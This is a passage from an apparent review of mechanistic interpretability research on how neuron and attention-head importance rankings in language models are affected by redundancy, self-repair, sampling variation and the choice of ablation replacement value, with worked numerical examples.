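Shilov and colleagues sampled prompts on which the group had already passed both tests, so the results at the two ends of the table, a low divergence with all six neurons and a high one with none, were to be expected. They did not require the group to keep working when any one neuron was removed.

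### Groups with an essential member

Not all such groups are redundant. Another group, with seven neurons in four layers, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" as the next word with near certainty. Without the group, it predicts "location" with a probability of 0.85.

One neuron in layer 23 is critical by itself within this group. In the same kind of subset test, removing it from the group raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model had been certain of a word, a divergence of 7.37 would mean the word's probability had fallen to about 0.0006.

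That result also comes from a model with the other feed-forward neurons in those layers already removed. Some of them might have made up for the missing neuron in the intact model, so the test shows only that no other member of the group can replace it.

### How common are such groups?

At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. The shuffled groups described earlier passed on about 3% in a smaller run. The 10.3% falls to 8.7% if a single group must pass across at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% with at least twelve layers. Groups of at most 16 neurons passed on 6.7% of the new prompts.

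A prompt counts as covered if a group accounts for what at least one layer contributes to the prediction, so the rest of the model may still contribute much to the prediction. The method also considers only the last token, so it would miss neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions in "2+5=". Changing the data or the clustering settings changes the groups it finds.

Many of the covered predictions are simple. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of the groups. Groups that complete common phrases accounted for 31.3% of the prompts these 5,281 covered, and groups for retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9%.

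The method can miss a group that has a backup outside it, because removing the group then changes the prediction too little for the group to pass the necessity test, even if the model normally relies on it. The 10.3% is therefore not an upper limit on how often small groups matter. It also isn't an estimate of how often neurons back each other up, because Shilov and colleagues ran the subset test on only four groups.

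### Many neurons, one direction

Neurons can also share a function by writing to the same direction in the layer's output, meaning the same weighted combination of its coordinates. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units compute explicit logical combinations such as "A and not B". One first-layer unit distinguishes frequent function words and punctuation from content words.

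Removing that unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing the direction it writes to, which other units share, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that researchers should ablate directions rather than units in a redundant network, because ablating units understates the importance of what they encode.

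The ratios are large partly because a random direction probably accounts for very little of the layer's activity. A random direction with the same amount of activity would be a stricter control. The model's feed-forward layers are unusual, so the size of the effect may differ in standard models. But the comparison shows how a feature can matter even when none of the units carrying it matters individually.

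### Later layers can make up for a loss

Early evidence for self-repair came from a mismatch between two measures of importance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared them for the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers recompute. The replacements came from 15 other prompts.

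For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be at least as large, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while the contributions of other attention layers barely changed. This pattern is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when it lost one.

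Late feed-forward layers also responded to the ablation, lowering the logit of the top answer less than they usually do in the intact model. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect closely predicted the size of the compensation, with a linear fit explaining 92% of the variance between prompts.

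Dropout can't be the reason, because the model's developers didn't use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally damage parts of a network and so favour networks that tolerate such damage.

### Compensation doesn't always hide importance

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to illustrate two meanings of compensation. The model's output is x + f, where x normally equals the input u, and ablation sets x to 0. In the first case, f = −x, so the output is always 0. In the second, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is ablated, so the output is always u.

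Ablating x changes nothing in either version, so x scores zero in both. In the first, zero is a fair measure of x's overall contribution, because a later component always cancels it. In the second, zero is misleading, because x supplies the entire output of the intact network. At layer 23, almost all the compensation came from feed-forward layers subtracting less, which is closer to the first version. A large direct effect with a small total effect is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not proof that ablation has missed something important.

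### Repair of single heads is partial and noisy

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for many of the models. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

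Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The repair was usually incomplete, and for a single head it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. An average score can therefore hide tokens with no repair and tokens with too much.

Some of this repair occurs without any head or neuron changing its behaviour. It comes from the model's division of the residual stream by its overall size, mentioned earlier. Replacing a head's output often lowers the divisor from S to a smaller number S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

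Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the rescaling restores 0.19 of the 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head's direct effect is largest, rescaling offsets about 30% of that effect on average. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating, and they treat the figure as a rough indication. They caution that this kind of repair may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that never occurred in training.

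The rest of the compensation comes from later heads and neurons. In one test on Llama-7B, researchers ablated a head near the end of the model. In more than 40% of cases, the neuron that compensated most, out of the 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Such neurons often lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less after the ablation, so in a signed ranking they would appear to count against the correct token.

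Which neurons respond depends on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was greatest, so the head had no fixed set of backup neurons. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and their changes partly cancelled out.

These experiments removed layers and heads, and included neurons mainly as parts that respond to the removal, so they don't show how often the model compensates for the loss of a single neuron. Rescaling probably matters less for most neurons than for heads, because one neuron usually contributes less to the size of the residual stream.

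### Backups that appear only after a removal

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used self-repair to find backups. Their main test used GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model with 144 attention heads, and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified three main heads that supply the right name and eight backup heads.

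The intact model's average margin was 2.57. The table shows how much different removals lowered it.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The three main heads directly add 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. When they are removed, the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises by a similar amount, from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the heads' compensation therefore comes from outside the documented backups, and much of that half comes from the other heads no longer reducing the margin overall.

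To score a head, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing it twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set S of other heads:

growth(u) = size(effect of u without S) − size(effect of u with S in place)

An effect is a list of changes in the logits of all tokens, and its size is

size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

Here vᵢ is the change in token i's logit, pᵢ is the token's original probability, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Gong and colleagues average the result over prompts. A change that is the same for every token doesn't affect the result. Growth is zero for an idle head, which has no effect in either condition, and for a head that is equally important in both. It is positive for a backup.

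### Why an idle neuron and a backup can look identical

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible to scores that examine one component at a time in the intact model. Their example amounts to the output

q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 while the main component is in place and 0 without it, and b is a backup with an activation of 1. A third neuron, n, also has an activation of 1 but isn't connected to the output.

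While q is 1, removing either b or n doesn't change the output, and the slope of the output with respect to each is 0. The two neurons also have the same activation, so no score based on activation, gradient and ablation effect can distinguish them. Once q is 0, the output depends entirely on b and not at all on n. A low single-ablation score therefore doesn't show whether a neuron is idle, has a backup or is itself a backup.

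The proof doesn't cover every method. The Shapley value gives q and b 0.5 each, as it did for s and t in the pruning example. Integrated gradients would do the same if q and b rose from zero together. The version that Gong and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small varied one attention layer at a time, so it usually left at least some of the main heads in place, and it did poorly at finding the backups.

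### How well does the conditional score work?

Gong and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each score separated the documented backup heads from the other heads. The set S contained the three main heads, which left 141 candidates.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, one layer at a time | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | 0.603 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.650 |
| Effect after removing S | 0.758 |
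| Growth in gradient times activation | 0.911 |
| Similarity of activity to the main heads | 0.93 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

These results use zero as the replacement value. Across four kinds of replacement, the AUC was 0.94 to 0.97 for growth and 0.60 to 0.75 for single ablation. Growth in gradient times activation did nearly as well, so comparing the two conditions matters more than the choice of measurement.

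The AUC was high, but only four of the eight heads with the greatest growth were documented backups, and single ablation put none of the eight in its top 20. The other four may also be backups that earlier work missed. In the freezing test for self-repair, Gong and colleagues removed S and held their top eight heads at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were frozen instead. This shows that the selected heads respond to the loss of S and help make up for it.

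Two controls make the result more convincing. Gong and colleagues replaced S with other sets of three heads at a similar depth whose removal disturbed the output about as much. The AUC fell to about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much damage their removal does. The second control addressed a possible circularity, since Kevin Wang and colleagues had used removal to identify the backups. With five backups chosen using only measurements on the intact model, growth had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

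Those five heads, and the high score for similarity of activity, show that real backups can leave traces in the intact model. The proof applies to perfectly dormant components measured one at a time, and comparing components with each other can reveal more.

The evidence outside this one behaviour is weaker. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared growth with how much each head actually contributed to repair in 12 tests involving four kinds of heads. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. On eight other models, they used the score to choose ten heads to remove along with a main set. Removing these heads always did more damage than removing random ones, but it did more damage than removing heads chosen by single ablation in only five models, and in one of those the difference was negligible.

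### Which partners should one remove?

Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so incomplete repair will often leave the most important ones near the top of a ranking. The ranking can therefore help someone find the main parts of a mechanism, but it is less reliable for someone deleting low-ranked neurons. Each neuron in the "an" group looks expendable while the other five remain, and a program that removes all six for that reason destroys the behaviour.

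A neuron's effect can grow after another neuron is removed because of either self-repair or this kind of redundancy. In the three-neuron example, redundancy makes b's effect rise once a is gone. The freezing test can then distinguish the two mechanisms.

The difficulty is choosing S. Gong and colleagues take the set of main components as given and leave finding it to other methods. Even with S fixed, measuring growth by ablation takes about two forward passes per candidate. The heads in their main test need 283 passes, but the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would need more than 900,000. They applied the score to 96 blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small, but only to check that the calculation could run.

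Gradients would require much less computation, since they score all neurons at once. Shilov and colleagues' method could be used to choose S, because neurons that repeatedly rank highly on the same prompts are natural candidates for removal together. The six "an" neurons turned up this way.

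## Does a ranking hold from one input or data sample to another?

A ranking of single neurons can change a lot from one input to the next, even when both pose the same kind of problem. Averaging over many inputs usually makes the ranking steadier, but the average for one task is little help in predicting which neurons matter for another. The main exceptions are a few neurons that score so high they rank at the top on almost any text.

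### Why an average can be stable when its parts are not

Rankings can differ between single inputs, between samples of inputs from one task, and between tasks. Collecting more data reduces the differences between samples, but it can't remove those between single inputs or between tasks, because the network may use different neurons for them.

Suppose neuron a scores 1 on 60% of inputs and 0 on the rest, while neuron b scores 1 on 40% of inputs and 0 on the rest, independently of a. On a single input, a outranks b with probability 0.36, b outranks a with probability 0.16, and otherwise they tie. If we average the scores over random samples of 100 inputs, a outranks b in more than 99% of samples. The average ranking is therefore stable across samples, but it matches the ranking on only 36% of individual inputs.

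The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, shows how fast averaging helps:

rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

Here r is the correlation between the neurons' scores on two single inputs, and rₙ is the correlation between their average scores on two separate sets of n inputs. If r is 0.1, rₙ is 0.53 with 10 inputs per set and 0.92 with 100. The formula assumes independent inputs from the same task. It is meant for Pearson correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

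### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied the repetition loops that Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes get stuck in while listing facts. In one list of the 88 constellations, the smallest model gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The researchers wanted to stop such loops by changing the weights of a few neurons.

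To find candidate layers, the researchers recorded a looping answer and looked for layers whose removal strongly changed the probability of the repeated token. They ranked the neurons in a candidate layer by gradient times activation, using the log probability of that token as the output. To check whether the ranking was stable, they repeated the procedure on six looping answers from each of two models, E4B and 31B. Answers to the same prompt differ only because the model picks its words partly at random.

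| | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, same prompt | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Rank correlation, different prompts | 0.007 | 0.138 |
| Top-100 overlap, same prompt | 0.097 | 0.205 |
| Top-100 overlap, different prompts | 0.081 | 0.198 |

In 31B, rankings from two answers to the same prompt were no more alike than rankings from answers to different prompts, so most of the variation seems to come from the individual answer. The choice of layer was also unstable. In both models, the layer with the strongest effect on the loop never matched the one Lazaridis and colleagues had originally selected.

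The overlaps were larger than chance would produce. A layer of E4B has 10,240 neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share about one neuron, while these lists shared about ten. A layer of 31B has roughly 21,500 neurons, so random lists would share about half a neuron on average, while these shared about twenty. The complete order was close to random, but some neurons tended to reappear near the top.

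Lazaridis and colleagues used the rankings to choose edits to four models. They removed three neurons from E4B and 1,062 from 31B. In E2B, the smallest model, they reversed the contribution of one neuron and amplified that of another. They disabled three experts in 26B, which has many of these feed-forward parts and routes each token through a few of them.

With the edits, loops on new prompts with new random seeds fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, 96 from each of four models. They fell from 18 to 2 in E4B, from 13 to 3 in 31B, from 6 to 1 in E2B and from 9 to 6 in 26B.

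For comparison, they made five random edits to each model, matched to the chosen edit in layer, size and type. In E4B, every random edit left more loops than the chosen one. In 26B, the chosen edit did no better than random ones. The result for 31B was mixed. When the model reasoned in text before answering, 27% of the unedited model's answers looped, compared with 17.5% on average after a random edit and 6% after the chosen edit. Removing 1,062 random neurons from that layer therefore gave, on average, nearly half the improvement of the chosen edit.

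### How an unstable ranking can supply useful candidates

Lazaridis and colleagues used the ranking only to make a shortlist, then edited the weights, generated complete answers and counted the loops. A ranking used this way only has to place useful neurons near the top more often than chance would, even if it doesn't put them in the right order.

Suppose 20 of a layer's 10,240 neurons could stop the loops, and each has a 10% chance of appearing in a ranking's top 100. That shortlist then has an 88% chance of containing at least one useful neuron, compared with 18% for 100 random neurons. Shortlists from two different answers would usually contain different useful neurons, but either one would probably include a neuron that stops the loops.

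The tests have to include new data, because a search through many candidates will find some that succeed by luck. Reversing one highly ranked neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, the same change only reduced loops from six to four, because it fixed five and caused three new ones.

The search in 31B suggests that different neurons may sustain loops on different prompts. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons separately on prompts about two television series, *Firefly* and *The Wire*. Removing the top 1,000 neurons on the first list and the top 100 on the second eliminated all 13 loops in 64 answers. Removing only neurons that ranked highly on both prompts left 9 to 11 loops.

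But the comparison isn't fair, because the shared sets contained only 10 to 33 neurons. When Lazaridis and colleagues added the two scores and removed the 1,000 neurons with the highest totals, only one loop remained. The number of neurons removed may matter more than whether they come from separate lists.

### Single neurons recur less often than whole components

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured stability on a larger scale, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores. They then identified the neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists and calculated what share of each example's list these neurons made up.

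The median share was 3.9% with a score based on integrated gradients and 4.5% with one based on relevance propagation. When Li and Subramani ranked attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks instead, the shares were 88.6% and 78.4%.

The low figures for neurons are partly due to the strict cutoff. Suppose a quarter of all neurons each appear on 40% of the lists, and the others never appear. Two lists would share about 40% of their members, four times as many as expected by chance. But no neuron would appear on half of the lists, so the measure would be zero.

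A small share can also be many neurons. In a model with 229,376 neurons, a figure of 3.9% implies that roughly 900 to 1,800 neurons recur on at least half of the examples. In most tasks, removing the recurring neurons did much more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

The figures for whole components probably overstate stability. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are feed-forward blocks, so a list of the top 10% has 23 places. In the Gemma 2 models, feed-forward blocks made up more than 93% of the recurring components under the integrated-gradients score. Two lists containing only feed-forward blocks would share at least 20 of their 23 members, whatever the inputs.

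Neurons differed more between tasks than whole components did. The recurring neurons for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons did. For whole components, the difference was 0.7 to 5.4 points. A component ranking carries over to new tasks largely because every task needs the components it identifies, but a neuron ranking has to be redone for each task.

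### Drawing a new sample

Much of the evidence on resampling concerns connections rather than neurons. A connection carries the output of one component to the input of another, and researchers call a selected set of components or connections a circuit. The results may not transfer exactly to neurons, but the ranking methods are similar. Researchers score each connection on many inputs, combine the scores and keep the most important connections.

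In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a connection's score varies between inputs. With exact interventions in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was often close to half the average score. With a fast gradient estimate, it often exceeded the average. Some of the variation therefore comes from the estimate and some from real differences between inputs.

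They then used bootstrap resampling, which makes new datasets of the same size by drawing inputs at random, with replacement, from the original. For each task, they selected a circuit using each of 100 such datasets and measured how much the circuits overlapped. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new data from the same generator.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied how common the input words were. In their main task, models had to copy a word from earlier in a sequence. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and drew three datasets for each of the five conditions. Across five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

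In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) used 128 images per class to select the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognize that class. They then repeated the selection with other images of the same class.

| Study | What changed | Overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | Bootstrap sample | 0.561 |
| Méloux and colleagues | New data from the same generator | 0.790 |
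| Méloux and colleagues | Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | New sample, same word frequency | 0.385 to 0.795 |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Different word frequency | 0.366 to 0.763 |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Different images of the same class | 0.6 to 0.8 |

For two sets of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their members, and an index of 0.8 means they share 89%.

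Méloux and colleagues suggest that the selected mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. This is doubtful because a new dataset of the same size should introduce roughly as much sampling noise as a bootstrap sample. The three averages may instead differ because the paraphrasing test left out one of the three tasks and because its circuits reproduced the models' answers much better, with an error rate of 15% compared with 44% for the bootstrap circuits.

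The index is also more sensitive to small differences when the lists are short. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one Llama model had between 3 and 33 connections. If two lists of six connections share five, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for rare and common words looked different, but they overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 less than circuits from different samples of the same frequency band. Repeated samples are essential for this comparison, because a single circuit from each band could have suggested that the model processes rare words in a special way.

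The differences between the connections selected for each band also had little to do with function. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the connections selected for only one band to the core shared by all conditions, accuracy on the other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as on that band. Only 1% to 2% of these band-specific connections appeared in all three samples, compared with 57% to 82% of those in the shared core. Keeping only the connections selected in most samples raised accuracy by about five points.

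The overlap was highest in the smallest model and lowest in the largest, partly because the lists differed in length. Circuits in the smallest model contained 31% of all connections, so random lists of that size would have an index of about 0.18. In the largest model they contained 2.8%, and random lists would have an index of about 0.01. An index of 0.385 still means that circuits from two samples in the same band differed a lot.

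### When more data doesn't help

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish noise that a better score can reduce from differences that remain. They drew four samples of 1,000 sentences from a dataset of about 10,000 and scored connections with conductance instead of integrated gradients. Overall, the circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with conductance as with integrated gradients, and often more. They attribute this to conductance weighting each slope by how far the activation moves at that step, while integrated gradients weights all steps equally.

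The circuit selected for a sentence can depend on the sentence's wording. Wu and colleagues selected a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentences followed several templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

An average over both groups depends on how many sentences come from each. Doubling the dataset would make that average more precise, but it would still mix the two groups. The average could also mislead someone who wants to change the model's behaviour. In one case, Wu and colleagues took a circuit from one sentence, where it was meant to encourage plural verbs, and applied it to another sentence, and the model shifted towards singular verbs.

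Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They studied small models and simple tasks, so their results don't establish how many distinct groups a larger model would have. The results do show that a ranking can have narrow error bars when sentences are resampled from one template and still not hold for another template.

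### Neurons that come first on almost any text

Qin and colleagues added noise to the input to find neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse, and they report almost perfect stability. With strong enough noise and enough noisy copies, they found the same critical neurons in repeated runs for any text longer than ten tokens, so they needed only one text per model.

This is compatible with the unstable rankings above, because stability depends on the gaps between scores as well as on how much the scores vary. For example, if three neurons score about 1,000 and all the others score between 0 and 10, a 20% variation in each score leaves the same three neurons at the top, but among the others, those with similar scores can swap places. The critical units that Qin and colleagues found probably have extremely large activations, which would put them far ahead of the rest. Their result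 concerns only which units belong to a small set, so it doesn't show that the order of the remaining units is stable.

### A neuron's contribution is spread over many inputs

A ranking also depends on whether the sample includes the inputs on which each neuron matters. Researchers often try to understand a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. To see whether those inputs are also enough for scoring, it helps to know how much of the neuron's effect they account for, which Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*.

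They zeroed each filter in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They ignored the sign of each change, so helpful and harmful effects both counted. The table shows how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Images included, highest activation first | First filter layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
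|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

In the first layer, a neuron's effect was spread almost evenly over all images. In the last layers it was more concentrated, but the tenth of images it affected most still accounted for less than half of the total. Ignoring the sign of each effect exaggerates the spread somewhat, because small chance effects on thousands of images add up instead of cancelling out.

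One neuron in the last group responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. If it helps recognize both, its rank could depend on how many dogs and ski slopes are in the sample. A sample of only the inputs that activate the neuron most would leave out the evidence of its role in recognizing dogs.

### How much data does a ranking need?

No single sample size is enough for every ranking, because the answer depends on how close the neurons' scores are. If a score has a standard deviation of σ between inputs, its average over n independent inputs has a standard error of σ/√n. For two neurons with independent scores whose true averages differ by d, the difference reaches two standard errors when

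n = 8σ² / d²

If σ is as large as the average score, which is not unusual for the gradient estimates that Méloux and colleagues examined, it takes 32 inputs to separate two neurons whose averages differ by 50%, and 3,200 if they differ by 5%. In a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, many scores are closer than that, so ranking the whole network reliably is usually impractical. Establishing that a neuron belongs in the top 1% is easier, unless its score is close to the cutoff.

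The amount of data needed for a stable ranking can vary a great deal. In *RACE*, 100 examples were nearly enough. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising Mishra's single-neuron correlation from 0.059 to 0.8 would take about 64 times as much data.

Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples and requiring an index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. They describe this threshold as tentative, and it should depend on the length of the list. A researcher can also report how often each neuron makes the top k, which shows which neurons consistently make the list, as a single average for the whole list can't. With 100 bootstrap samples, this frequency has a standard error of about five percentage points for a neuron that makes the list about half the time.

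In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn such frequencies into a guarantee. They start with a set of images of one class. In each round, they delete each image with probability p and select the highest-scoring neurons using the images that remain. If a neuron is selected in more than a fraction τ of the rounds, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is left out in more than a fraction τ, they certify it as outside the circuit. Otherwise they leave it undecided.

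Now suppose someone changes r of the images. A round deletes all the changed images with probability pʳ, and such a round gives the same result as before. The neuron's selection frequency can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A neuron that started above τ will still be selected in more than half of the rounds as long as

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, the limit is five images. The drawback is that each round uses only about a tenth of the data. The bound also guarantees only a majority, so a neuron could still fall below τ and become undecided. It covers only a few changes to one dataset, which is a much weaker condition than agreement with an entirely new sample.

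The certified circuits, which leave out the undecided neurons, were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones on images that differed from the original set in style or setting, and they used up to 41% fewer neurons. The circuit for African crocodiles no longer included a neuron that responded to birds.

Error bars also depend on what the researcher resamples. Lazaridis and colleagues estimated that their edit to E4B reduced loops by 16.7 percentage points. When they resampled individual answers, the 95% interval ran from 8.3 to 25 points. When they resampled the six prompts and then the answers to each, it ran from −2.1 to 49. The wider interval is the relevant one for using the edit on new prompts, and generating more answers to the same six prompts would do little to narrow it.

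## Does a ranking depend on what replaces the neuron's activation?

A ranking can depend heavily on the replacement value. If a neuron has a large activation that hardly changes between inputs, setting it to zero may do a lot of damage, while setting it to its average does almost none. The neuron can therefore rank near the top under zero replacement and near the bottom under average replacement. Studies that compare kinds of ablation on whole groups of neurons mostly report similar results across kinds, but the largest study selected its groups in a way that tends to exclude neurons like this.

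### What each kind of ablation removes

*Zero ablation* shows what the network loses if someone deletes the neuron and changes nothing else, as a simple pruning program does. But zero is an odd value for a neuron whose activation is usually about 3, and later layers may receive a combination of values that never occurs in use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes this problem for attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can disturb later components that matter, so the irrelevant one may look important. A reduced model needed more components to keep its performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

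*Mean ablation* replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes the part of the activation that varies across that set and keeps the part that is constant. In the three-neuron example, if c equals 1 on every input, zero ablation lowers the output by 0.3 and mean ablation leaves it unchanged. The average can also be an unnatural value. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, its average is 5, a value it never takes.

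*Resample ablation* replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a different input, which tests whether the output depends on how the two inputs differ. The neuron does produce this value in normal use, but the value may be inconsistent with the other activations, which still come from the original input.

*Optimal ablation*, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss:

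a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ loss with hᵢ = a ]

Li and Janson replace the neuron's activation with a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss. There is no formula for a*, so they search for it by gradient descent. The increase in loss with a* in place measures how much the network depends on information from the neuron. No other replacement that is independent of the current input can give a lower average loss, because the expected loss with random replacement values is an average of the losses for the separate constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of them. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss from other replacements to "spoofing", meaning that the replacement misleads later layers as well as withholding information from them. The best constant may still be a value the neuron never takes, and finding it requires a separate search for each neuron or group.

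The choice of replacement can change a ranking. For example, suppose a neuron's activation has average μ and standard deviation σ, and the output changes in proportion to the activation.

| Replacement | Average squared change in the activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² |
| Mean | σ² |
| Value from an independent input | 2σ² |

Resampling gives 2σ² because both the original value and its replacement vary. If one neuron has μ = 3 and σ = 0.1, another has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and their weights are equal, zero ablation ranks the nearly constant neuron first (9.01 versus 1). Mean ablation ranks it second (0.01 versus 1), as does resampling.

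Gradient scores also require choosing a replacement value. Multiplying the gradient by the activation hᵢ assumes that this value is zero. For a different value r, one multiplies the gradient by hᵢ − r instead.

### Twelve neurons in Qwen3-0.6B

Yavuz found a group of neurons for which zero ablation and resampling give almost completely different results. The small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The prompt included three worked examples. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other letter.

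Yavuz zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21 one at a time, changing only the activation at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz then selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by gradient times activation, and replaced all 12 activations together in several ways.

| Replacement | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
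| Values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| *Zero, for 12 random neurons* | 0% |

The 95% interval for zeroing the selected neurons is 26% to 30%. The random neurons came from the same layers as the selected ones, in the same proportions.

By the usual standards, these 12 neurons look like a good discovery. Across all 4,096 subsets, the effect of zeroing a subset was almost exactly the sum of its members' separate effects. The subsets kept nearly the same order on reworded questions, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect of any single neuron on all ten questions, and it still did when Yavuz swapped the two options. On ten new questions, zeroing the original 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%, and repeating the selection put neuron 692 first every time.

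But the activations barely varied between questions. A typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions, so setting it to zero changed it about 20 times as much as replacing it with that average did.

These neurons resemble g in the earlier example, where the output was g × c and only c depended on the answer. The correct letter is A for some questions and B for others, so a constant signal that favoured one letter wouldn't raise the margin every time. The signal more likely strengthens whichever answer the rest of the network supports. The model depends on that signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about a particular question.

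The random-neuron control can't detect this, because it compares different neurons under the same replacement. It rules out that losing any 12 neurons would lower the margin. But zeroing removes both the constant and varying parts of an activation, so zeroing the selected neurons will lower the margin more than zeroing random ones, whichever part the prediction depends on. Resampling the same neurons changes only the replacement. It leaves the constant part in place, so any damage must come from differences between the two questions.

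The experiment covered one small model and 20 questions, with one random group per question. All the questions were about capitals and had the same format. The neurons might therefore help the model recognize a multiple-choice question, or a question about capitals, and resampling from other capital questions would not reveal that. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that take two steps to answer, replacing the important neurons' activations with values from other questions did disrupt the answers.

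### The replacement helps define the task

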